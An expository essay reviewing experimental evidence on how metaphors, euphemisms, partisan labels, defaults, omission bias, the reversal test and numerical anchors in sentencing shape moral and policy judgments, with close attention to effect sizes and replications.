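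In two of the experiments, people also gave their preferences before reading the report. They favored enforcement more afterwards, whichever word they had read. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime has this effect. However, the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about a city where crime had just soared, so people may have had a good reason to change their answers.

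Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, and a new sample rated it 37 in 2014. The researchers therefore counted this policy as reform and pooled Steen and colleagues' data for the original text with data from a new experiment. Among the 876 people in the pooled data, 34.0% of those who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus".

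This is weak support for the original claim. Under the old coding, the same data show the opposite pattern, with 54% of "beast" readers and 61% of "virus" readers choosing enforcement. The result therefore depends on how researchers classify one ambiguous policy, which was also the only one whose popularity differed significantly between the groups. Welfare and job creation, a reform policy, was if anything more popular among "beast" readers. The gap between 34.0% and 29.6% is not statistically significant by itself. It became significant in a model that allowed the effect to differ by sex, where the metaphor influenced women but had almost no effect on men.

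In another experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky avoided the ambiguous policy and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Among "beast" readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers (a Cohen's d of about 0.17). The paper's significant result (p = 0.039) comes from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08.

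The same experiment undermines a 2011 claim that the choice of metaphor divided people more than their politics did. In the experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols. That 22-point gap was almost three times as large as the gap between people given different metaphors.

A small German experiment was inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and found more support for enforcement among those who read the "beast" metaphor. The difference was significant only when they excluded the 26% of answers that mixed both approaches equally and used a one-sided test. It was not significant under the original coding.

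Research on other political metaphors also points to small effects. Across 91 experiments with 34,783 participants, metaphorical messages shifted people's views by an average Cohen's d of 0.11 compared with literal ones. The average was only 0.04 in experiments that varied metaphorical words, or about two percentage points in an evenly divided audience. It was 0.22 in experiments that built the whole message around a comparison, such as covering an election as if it were a military campaign, but those messages also differed in content, so this result is weaker evidence about the power of a label.

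These averages compare a metaphor with neutral language. The gap between two metaphors that shift opinion in opposite directions should be larger, perhaps twice as large, but the effect of single words would still be far below the 0.42 of the first experiment. The choice between "beast" and "virus" probably has little influence, if any, on what people want to do about crime.

### Euphemisms for harmful acts

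Experiments on euphemism test moral judgment more directly, because participants evaluate an act rather than propose a policy. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested pairs of agreeable and disagreeable terms on 1,906 US residents. In one example, a woman works at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse". Other pairs included "neutralizing" and "killing", and "enhanced interrogation" and "torture". People judged the actions more favorably when they read the agreeable term.

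*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes the four studies. In the first two, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and whether the statement about it was true, deceptive or strictly speaking a lie. In the third, they rated the speaker's moral character and trustworthiness, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. Participants considered both kinds of statement largely true and easy to distinguish from lies, and they trusted speakers who used either kind much more than they trusted liars.

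Listeners understandably hesitate to call a euphemism a lie. A liar asserts something he believes to be false, and a listener can check it. An official who says that prisoners underwent "enhanced interrogation" has asserted very little, and can answer a challenge by saying that this is the official term. His critic then has to argue about whether the term fits rather than whether something happened. But a speaker can seem more honest than a liar and still lose some trust by avoiding plain words.

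*The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) reports that in the fourth study, giving some participants factual details about the event reduced the influence of the terms but did not eliminate it. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from missing information. Someone who knows only that a prisoner underwent "torture" has learned that he suffered severely, while "enhanced interrogation" leaves this open, so it is reasonable to judge the two reports differently. Once a reader knows what the interrogators did, the label adds much less information, and any remaining influence is closer to a framing effect in the strict sense. A summary by a person or an AI system can strengthen a euphemism by keeping the soft term and cutting the details.

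Euphemisms also affect judgments of wrongdoing in business. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* reports experiments with 3,081 participants in total, in which softer terms for bribery and fraud made the offenses seem less serious and reduced people's desire to punish them. *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* reports an experiment with six scenarios about corporate social responsibility. Euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable, but they also made people judge ethical practices more favorably. Concealment cannot easily explain the second result, since a company has no reason to hide its good conduct, so agreeable words seem to make almost anything sound a little better.

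### Labels for policies

Political opponents often choose different labels for the same policy. Walker's later experiments, for example, used three descriptions of one change to voting rules: a label that liberals would favor ("expand voting rights"), a label that conservatives would favor ("reduce election security"), and a plain description that mentioned relaxing voter ID requirements and expanding mail-in voting. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about such policies when each group read its own side's label than when both read the plain description.

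People also rated a speaker who used their own side's language as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than one who used the plain description, and they distrusted speakers who used the other side's language. A politician who wants her own voters' trust therefore has a reason to avoid neutral terms. So does a chatbot developer, if users prefer answers in their own vocabulary. A chatbot that matched its users' vocabulary would show liberals and conservatives different labels, and Walker found more disagreement when the two groups saw different labels.

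Steen and colleagues, however, found in their experiments that calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" did not change opinion. They suggest that a metaphor may matter only when people need it to understand the topic, and most adults already know what they think about crime. Participants in the euphemism experiments, by contrast, were judging fictional people and knew almost nothing else about them. "Expand voting rights" also contains a claim about what the policy would do, whereas "crime is a beast" gives readers little information about crime. If this explanation is right, labels have most influence on people who know little about the case and who treat the label as evidence. In their review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude that framing is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable.

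### How a label influences judgment

A label classifies an act or problem, and people then think about it as they think about other things in that class. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite Kelling's argument about a police force looking for a serial rapist. The police had information that could have helped people protect themselves, but kept it secret to set traps, and the man attacked 11 girls in 15 months. Kelling blamed the idea of police work as a hunt, in which catching the criminal comes before protecting the community. The case illustrates how a classification might guide action, though the police could have had other reasons for secrecy.

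A word can also bring associations to mind without classifying anything. To test whether associations alone could sway people, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before showing participants a report with no metaphor in it. Enforcement was about equally popular in both groups, at 64% and 65%. The metaphor also had no detectable effect when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. This is plausible, but each experiment had fewer than 240 participants, probably too few to detect the effect if it is as small as later research suggests.

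Associations may matter more for euphemisms. Kara-Yakoubian notes that nobody knows which properties make a euphemism effective, though one possibility is the feelings it arouses. Gusterson (2014) compares "enhanced interrogation" to the advertising phrase "new and improved", and argues that such terms also dull the distress of the people who inflict pain. That would be more serious than a change in observers' opinions, but Walker and colleagues tested only observers.

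Some labels also imply a verdict. Calling a manager's conduct "fraud" tells readers that the writer thinks he did something wrong, and trusting readers may accept this without seeing the reasons. "Irregular accounting" leaves the verdict open, but it may also suggest that there is little to condemn.

### Labels that contain a verdict

One test of whether two labels differ only in framing is whether a person who knows all the facts and understands both terms could accept one and reject the other. In the United States, "estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax on property people leave when they die, so nobody who knows this can consistently support one and oppose the other. "Death tax" can still mislead people who don't know the law, because it suggests that everyone's heirs have to pay, when only large estates are taxable.

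"Murder" means wrongful or unlawful killing, so a person can agree that a woman killed an attacker and deny that she murdered him. Calling a murder justified, unlike calling a killing justified, is close to a contradiction. Someone who condemns "murder" and excuses "killing" is therefore responding to a moral claim, not falling for a frame, and her listeners should ask whether that claim is true of the case.

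"Torture" lies between these examples. Its core meaning is the deliberate infliction of severe pain or suffering, so whether an act qualifies depends largely on what happened. A person can argue without contradiction that torture would be justified to find a hidden bomb. Yet the word also carries strong condemnation, and calling an act torture has legal consequences. A speaker may avoid the word to keep from prejudging the case or to hide what took place.

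Avoiding the word "torture" is not automatically neutral, as the history of waterboarding shows. In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a restrained prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. FindLaw's *Tortured Language* reports that the United States sentenced a Japanese officer to 15 years of hard labor in 1947 for waterboarding an American civilian, and that the New York Times called the technique torture when it covered the Khmer Rouge in the 1970s. A newspaper that calls the same act torture when foreign interrogators do it, but not when American ones do, is applying a double standard.

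No single word can replace "murder" or "torture" without losing part of the meaning. "Killing" leaves out the claim that the act was wrong, and "enhanced interrogation" leaves out the severe pain. A speaker who wants listeners to reach their own verdict can instead describe what happened. But when the facts clearly meet the definition of torture, avoiding the word makes the matter sound more doubtful than it is. AI companies that test their chatbots for loaded language have to allow for this, because a strict ban on such words would sometimes make answers less accurate.

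### One question in three vocabularies

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would let doctors prescribe a lethal drug to terminally ill adults who ask for it, and that the patients would take the drug themselves. A pollster, a campaigner or a chatbot could put the moral question in at least three ways:

| Question | What the labels presuppose or leave out |
|---|---|
| Should doctors be allowed to assist in patients' suicides? | The act belongs with other suicides, which doctors normally try to prevent. The question does not mention that the patients are already dying. |
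| Should dying patients be allowed to choose death with dignity? | Patients without this choice may die without dignity. The question mentions neither the drug nor the doctor. |
| Should doctors be allowed to prescribe a lethal drug that terminally ill adults can take to end their lives? | The wording takes no position on whether the act is suicide or dignified. It leaves out the patients' suffering and alternatives such as palliative care. |

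A woman who answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while knowing that both refer to this law, is being inconsistent. But the labels are not interchangeable, because each implies a claim that informed people dispute. Supporters may say that these patients are already dying and only choose the time and manner, so their decision is more like refusing treatment than like suicide. Opponents may reply that the drug, not the disease, kills them. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether "suicide" is the right word, because they disagree about which similarities matter morally.

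The third wording is the best place to start, since both sides can recognise the law in it. It is not perfectly neutral, because supporters may find "lethal drug" harsh and opponents may say that clinical language hides what is wrong with the practice. The woman can then turn each label into an argument and examine its premises. "Assisted suicide" becomes the argument that the law would let doctors help patients commit suicide, and that doctors should never do this. She might reject the first premise because she thinks the act is more like refusing treatment. Or she might accept that it is suicide but deny that it is always wrong for a doctor to help. "Death with dignity" implies that a patient who dies slowly under good care has lost her dignity, which many people who have nursed a dying parent would deny.

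## Defaults, the status quo and harm by omission

A default, unlike a label, changes what happens if people choose nothing. Under an opt-in (explicit consent) system for organ donation, only people who sign up count as donors. Under an opt-out (presumed consent) system, everyone counts as a donor unless they object. People who have decided whether to donate should end up with the same status under both systems, unless the paperwork puts them off.

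### Organ donation

In 2003, the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to settle whether they were organ donors. One group read that residents were donors by default, another read that they were not, and a third had to choose without a default. Anyone could change the preset answer with one click. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, ran a preregistered replication with 1,446 Americans. The table gives the percentage who agreed to donate:

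| Default | Johnson and Goldstein | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not a donor (opt-in) | 42% | 62.5% |
| Donor (opt-out) | 82% | 73.5% |
| None | 79% | 69.7% |

The effect replicated but shrank from 40 percentage points to 11 (from about 0.98 to 0.28 in Cohen's d). The margins of error of the two estimates do not overlap, so the drop is probably not due to chance alone. Attitudes may have changed between the two experiments, since far more people in the replication agreed to donate under the opt-in rule. In both experiments, the group without a default answered much like the opt-out group. The preset "no" therefore seems to have discouraged donation more than the preset "yes" encouraged it.

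Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated an experiment on whether people wanted to hear about further health surveys, a choice with little moral content. The default had no overall effect, but the wording apparently had a large one. When the label read "Notify me", 91.7% accepted, compared with 28.9% when it read "Do NOT notify me" and people had to answer "no" to accept. But in a similar question about receiving information on organ donation, more people accepted with the negative label than with the positive one.

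In the survey question, 92% answered "yes" to the positive label and 71% to the negative one. In the organ donation question, 25% and 35% did. Misreading would explain both results. Many people probably answered the general question printed above the label, which asked whether they were interested, and overlooked the "NOT" in the negative label.

Johnson and Goldstein's best-known evidence compares European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting to organ donation, compared with between 86% and almost 100% in seven opt-out countries. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, calls the psychologist Dan Ariely's popular presentation of a chart of these figures misleading. The opt-in figures count people who signed up, while the opt-out figures count everyone who did not object, including people who had never heard of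 the register. In most countries, families also make the final decision, regardless of the person's registered status.

The difference in actual donations is much smaller. Using data from 1991 to 2001, and allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. That is a 16% increase, although average registered consent was more than six times as high in the opt-out countries. In a country of 60 million, even this increase would mean about 140 more donors a year and, at three transplants per donor, about 400 more transplants.

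Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, likewise report a significantly higher donation rate in countries with presumed consent (opt-out) laws. But countries do not choose their consent laws at random, and those that adopt presumed consent may also hire more transplant coordinators. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and recommends investment in the health services that procure organs.

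### The size of default effects

Published studies suggest a larger effect than the organ donation replication. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis of defaults in fields including pensions, electricity and charity, with a pooled d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports 0.58, but from only 14 results and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Many of the choices studied are financial or commercial, and the first meta-analysis found defaults more effective for consumer decisions than for environmental ones, so neither average can be assumed to hold for moral choices.

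Defaults are one kind of nudge. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes a 2022 meta-analysis in which Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects of nudges from over 200 studies. The average effect was d = 0.43, and they acknowledged moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that properly correcting for this bias leaves no evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Goldstein, who ran the original organ donation experiment, also rejected the optimistic reading in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

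Evidence from outside the journals also suggests that the published average is too high. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who found larger effects in published research than in trials by American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for governments. But some interventions may work even if the average effect across hundreds of dissimilar ones is near zero. Publication bias in other studies is little reason to doubt the 11-point effect in the preregistered organ donation replication.

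### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually offer three explanations. The simplest is that changing a default takes effort, and thinking about one's own death is unpleasant. This may explain much of the gap between countries, because people who want to change their status have to find and send a form. It explains less in the online experiments, where changing the answer took one click, although people could still avoid thinking about the question by keeping the preset answer.

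People may also take the default as a recommendation. A new resident who reads that everyone is a donor unless they object may infer that the state considers donation the right thing to do. This is another case of the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie describe, so the inference should disappear if people learn that somebody chose the default by tossing a coin.

The third explanation is that people treat the default as their reference point and count any change from it as a mixture of gains and losses. Suppose a man gives the thought of helping strangers a value of 10 and the thought of surgeons removing his organs a value of −6. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, joining the donor register brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 13.5, so he stays off it. If he is already on it, leaving brings a gain of 6 and a loss of 22.5, so he stays on.

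These explanations have different moral implications. If effort is the cause, an opt-out system registers some people who object but never opt out, and an opt-in system misses some willing donors who never sign up. If people follow the default as a recommendation, they have made a decision, though perhaps without hearing the reasons for it. If the reference point is the cause, neither system shows what the man in the example wants, because he would defend his current status under both.

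Telling people about a nudge may not protect them from it. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review that covers research on nudges, disclosing a nudge does not change its influence, but that influence does depend on whether people already wanted the option it promotes. A default should therefore influence people most when they are undecided or mildly in favor, and least when they are firmly opposed.

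### Harm by omission

Accepting a default may also feel morally safer, because the person has not done anything. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe their best-known demonstration, from 1990, in which participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

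A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9. The average limit in this group was about 5, and some would accept no risk. If a million children faced these odds and the vaccine killed 6 in 10,000, 600 would die if all were vaccinated, while 1,000 would die if every parent had a limit of 5 and refused.

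Loss aversion fits the average answer well. If parents count deaths from the vaccine as losses and prevented flu deaths as gains, and weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily, their limit should be 10 divided by 2.25, or about 4.4. But Baron and Ritov point out that loss aversion cannot explain why some people accept no risk, unless they give the prevented deaths no weight.

Missing information makes people more reluctant to vaccinate. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) reports that participants were even less willing when only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine. The overall risk was the same, and parents could not find out whether their child belonged to the group.

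To study real decisions, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine (*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*). Baron and Ritov report that mothers who showed omission bias were more resistant to vaccinating their children. It is unclear whether the bias caused the resistance, since a mother who already distrusts vaccines may accept only a low vaccine risk in a hypothetical case for that reason.

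Critics such as Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb have argued that vaccination is a poor test. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarizes their objections that the subject is morally complicated and that the task makes participants weigh small probabilities, when researchers could simply ask them whether they would vaccinate.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron published an experiment in 1991 that avoids both problems. John, a club tennis player, has dinner with the champion Ivan Lendl the night before they play each other. John knows that cayenne pepper makes Lendl ill, and he plans to recommend a salad dressing that contains it. In one ending, he recommends it. In the other, Lendl orders the dressing before John can speak, and John says nothing. Of 33 participants who compared the endings, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing,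 and nobody thought the reverse. The other 23 saw no moral difference.

Jamison and colleagues repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending. People rated John's conduct as more immoral when he recommended the dressing (d = 0.45). The difference was about the same (0.47) in a second story, in which a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps silent. However, people who read about an action also thought the character intended the harm more, so some of them may have been condemning a worse motive and not the action itself. The original design is better on this point because people who read both endings can see that John has the same plan in each.

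Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) and found an average effect of 0.45 (Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d). The confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and tests for publication bias gave mixed results. The effect was stronger for judgments of wrongness and blame than for decisions. The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. An earlier version, summarized in Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, had the same number of samples and articles but an average of 0.74 or 0.80, depending on the statistical model.

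### Whether doing and allowing really differ

Baron and Ritov call the preference for omissions a bias because it keeps people from getting the outcomes they want. This assumes that people care only about outcomes, but a person may also want not to be a killer. Many philosophers think that she would be right to want this, and that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help.

Philippa Foot defended this view with two rescue cases. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide passes a single person who will die without help. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think only the first driver acts permissibly. Foot argued that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. Without this distinction, morality would also be extremely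 demanding, because anyone who spent money on a holiday instead of famine relief would be as guilty as someone who killed for the same sum.

The philosopher James Rachels had attacked the distinction in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad, and John's silence at dinner is similar to Jones's inaction. Defenders of the distinction can agree about Jones and John, who want the harm and could easily prevent it, but still deny that doing and allowing harm are equivalent when the motives are decent and helping is burdensome.

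The distinction gives a parent little reason to refuse the vaccine in the 1990 experiment. Foot's trapped man would die to benefit other people, whereas the vaccinated child benefits from the lower risk. The choice is harder for a health official who orders vaccination for a whole population, because the vaccine would kill some children who would have survived the epidemic. Participants seem sensitive to this, as Baron and Ritov report that omission bias fell sharply when people learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu. Someone who objects on principle to sacrificing one child for another would respond the same way.

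Standard moral dilemmas make it hard to tell whether someone is following a moral rule or just dislikes acting. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) note that the option with the better consequences usually requires action, while a person can obey the rule by doing nothing. Someone who refuses to throw the trolley switch may believe that killing is wrong or may prefer not to get involved. To tell these motives apart, researchers need cases in which obeying the rule requires action. Baron and Goodwin criticize one attempt to construct such cases.

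### The reversal test

A preference for the status quo also affects judgments about policy, where it can be mistaken for caution. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of their examples, a survey of California electricity customers, 60.2% of those with reliable service preferred their existing combination of reliability and price, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. This is a consumer choice, and people may have arranged their lives around their supply, but Bostrom and Ord suspect that a similar attachment distorts ethical judgment.

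Their reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall. If a change in the opposite direction also seems worse to her, she has to explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. Most possible levels are not the best one nearby, so it would be a coincidence if the existing level were. If she has no explanation, she has reason to suspect status quo bias.

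Suppose a government spends $5 billion a year on foreign aid, and a minister believes that spending $6.25 billion would do more harm than good. If he doesn't think $4 billion would be better either, he has to explain what is special about $5 billion. It isn't enough to say that the government has always spent that much, but he might have a good answer, for example that aid agencies have enough trained staff to spend $5 billion well but no more.

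Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is for people who defend the present level of a trait, such as intelligence, by citing the disruption or risks of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to cause mild brain damage, and everyone takes a safe treatment that raises intelligence to cancel it out. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the treatment would be strong even if no poison had ever appeared.

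The same steps work for the aid budget. Suppose the currency loses a fifth of its value, so that $5 billion buys only what $4 billion did before. The minister agrees to raise the budget to $6.25 billion, which keeps the amount of aid the same. Then the currency recovers. If he would now leave the budget at $6.25 billion, he has accepted the level he originally opposed. If he would cut it back to $5 billion, he has been consistent, and the test gives no reason to suspect bias.

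However, the double reversal test may replace one bias with another. Cutting the aid budget and adding poison to the water are both harmful acts, and people may reject them for that reason rather than because they think the higher level is better. The minister can guard against this by comparing the two budgets directly, as if he were advising a new country that had no aid program.

The simple test is also weaker when someone has already carefully adjusted the quantity. A doctor who set a patient's dose by trial and error has a reason to think it should go neither up nor down. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar defense for features that evolution has tuned, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, provided that what evolution favored is still good for people. They also agree that the costs of change can justify leaving things alone. Making everyone four inches taller, for example,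 would bring few benefits and require new clothes, buildings and vehicles.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overestimate how often the reversal test is useful and overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof. The test requires a quantity that can go up or down, so it cannot be used to decide whether to abolish the death penalty. It also deals only with consequences, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, so it does not address the objection that a change would violate a right.

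Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, makes the more basic objection that a bias toward the status quo can be fully rational. On one view he discusses, people have reason to preserve valuable things because they already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. A village might reasonably refuse to swap its old church for a finer building. This defense applies better to churches, forests and languages than to the minister's case, because people do not value a budget of exactly $5 billion in this way.

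### What counts as doing nothing

The status quo can mean the present level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The double reversal test relies on this difference, and anyone who describes a choice can exploit it. A finance ministry can present $5 billion of aid as the existing level, so that an increase seems to need a special reason. An aid charity can point out that the budget expires every year, so doing nothing would mean no aid.

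Baron and Ritov report that in their 1992 study, people favored giving up the status quo when they read that keeping it required action and giving it up did not. When both options required action, people had no preference for the status quo. Schweitzer later found some preference for it in that situation, so a dislike of acting probably doesn't fully explain why people favor the status quo.

In a hospital, the same decision can be described as an act or an omission. Baron and Ritov note that many people would refuse to end life-sustaining treatment that they would not have started. A doctor can tell a daughter that her father will stay on the ventilator unless she asks the staff to stop. Or the doctor can propose a three-day trial, after which the staff will stop unless she asks them to continue. She has the same choice in both cases, but if she says nothing, treatment continues in the first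 and ends after three days in the second. The doctor can also change only the wording. "Letting nature take its course" makes the end of treatment sound like inaction, while "switching off the ventilator" makes it sound like something she would be doing to him.

An AI adviser can describe one option as the present course and the others as departures from it, though it cannot set a hospital's default. Some language models also have an omission bias. The user may already have chosen the baseline in wording the question. A man who asks "Should I tell my brother that his wife is having an affair?" treats silence as doing nothing, but if he asks "Should I keep hiding the affair from my brother?", he treats it as something he is doing.

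Requiring everyone to choose removes the preset answer but leaves some people without a choice on record. When Virginia asked residents whether they would be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided, so the state still needed a rule for what to do with their organs if they died.

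## Arbitrary numbers in punishment and sentencing

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later numerical judgments toward it. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates.

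Courts are a natural place to study how anchoring affects moral judgment, because judges and jurors have to express what someone deserves in months or dollars. If a random number influences a judge, two people who committed the same crime may spend different lengths of time in prison.

### The dice experiment

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported four experiments with legal professionals. In the third, junior lawyers with some courtroom experience read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the German penal code. They threw dice to determine how many months of probation the prosecutor would demand, and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either 3 or 9. Each lawyer said whether the demand was too low, too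 high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

Lawyers who rolled a 9 with dice chose longer sentences than those who rolled a 3. Asked afterwards, 79% said the dice had no relevance to their decision. Englich suggests that some of the other 21% may have noticed that the number influenced them, without believing that it should have.

The first two experiments used other irrelevant numbers. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis, give the size of each effect:

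| Source of the number | Participants | Sample | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist asks whether the sentence will be above or below one year, or three years | Legal professionals | 42 | 0.83 |
| A prosecutor's demand of 3 or 9 months, described as random | Judges and prosecutors | 39 | 0.71 |
| Loaded dice showing 3 or 9 | Junior lawyers | 52 | 0.80 |

The judges and prosecutors in the second experiment had 13 years of experience on average, but they might not have believed that the number was random. Using dice to choose the number removed that doubt.

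Experience did not reduce the effect, although samples this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Englich reports that in related research, experts in criminal law felt more confident about their sentences than other legal professionals did, but their confidence was unrelated to how much the number had influenced them.

### Numbers that carry information

Unlike an arbitrary number, a real prosecutor's demand is based on study of the case. The prosecutor presumably asks for more when the crime is worse, so an uncertain judge can reasonably give the demand some weight. Englich cites analyses of court files in which judges relied heavily on prosecutors' requests, but we can't tell from those files whether the requests anchored the judges or the judges were responding sensibly to the same facts as the prosecutors.

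Experiments can isolate the effect of a prosecutor's demand by attaching different demands to the same case. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months, or about 11 extra days for each extra month demanded. The difference is hard to defend as deference to an expert, because a student's guess deserves hardly any weight.

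Some irrelevant numbers have less influence. In another study, a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Bystranowski and colleagues list effects of 0.92 and 0.16 for two comparisons from that study.

The prosecutor's demand can also affect the judge through the defense. In an experiment Englich describes, defense lawyers recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor demanded 34 months than when the prosecutor demanded 12, although none of them said they had tried to adapt to the demand. A second group, made up of judges and prosecutors, then saw both sides' demands. Most of the prosecutor's influence on this group came from having raised the defense's recommendation.

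When the defense in the shoplifting case spoke first and asked for one month, the prosecutor's demand no longer had an anchoring effect, which helped the defendant. In a similar experiment, stronger defense arguments did not help, even though participants could tell them from weak ones. Letting the defense go first would not necessarily make sentences fairer, since judges might then anchor on the defense's number.

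### Damages requested and awarded

In civil cases, the plaintiff's lawyer often requests a specific sum. In 1996, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested the effect of this request by having students decide a simulated personal injury case. According to the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, larger requests led to larger awards, even when the request was extreme. Compared with the lowest request, the three higher ones had effect sizes of 1.23, 1.94 and 2.47. These figures are very rough because the meta-analysis lists only 11 to 14 people for each comparison.

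The students who saw larger requests did not consider the harm more severe, so they apparently did not raise their awards because they took a large request as evidence of a serious injury. Englich reports that the request also influenced how likely people thought it was that the defendant had caused the injuries. This is harder to excuse than a higher award, because the sum a lawyer asks for is almost no evidence of who caused an accident.

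Actual jurors may be more skeptical. Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, studied deliberations in 31 cases in which the jury awarded damages. Jurors often called requests for pain and suffering damages outrageous, and these requests influenced them less than requests based on objective evidence, such as bills. The study shows that jurors can discount a number they distrust, but it cannot show how much they would have awarded without hearing it.

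### How large the effect is

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Some studies compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, while others compared a high anchor with a low one. The gap is usually larger in the second kind, because the two anchors shift judgments in opposite directions.

| Results included | Anchor / no anchor (d) | High / low anchor (d) |
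|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Numbers from a party to the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |

An effect of 0.62 means that if two judges decide the same case, the one who saw the higher number will give the heavier penalty about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the numbers had no effect. The correction is only a rough guide because it used the trim-and-fill method, which added 14 imputed results to each group of studies.

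Legal professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople in both kinds of study, but neither difference was statistically significant. Irrelevant numbers also did not have a significantly smaller effect than numbers from a party. However, the "irrelevant" category includes awards in unrelated cases and a journalist's suggestion, which some people may consider informative, so this comparison is not a clean test of random numbers.

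Research outside the law gives more reason to doubt that random numbers have much influence. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 (Hedges' g), which remains large after correction for extensive publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random. There is therefore stronger evidence for the influence of a plaintiff's or prosecutor's figure than for the influence of a dice roll.

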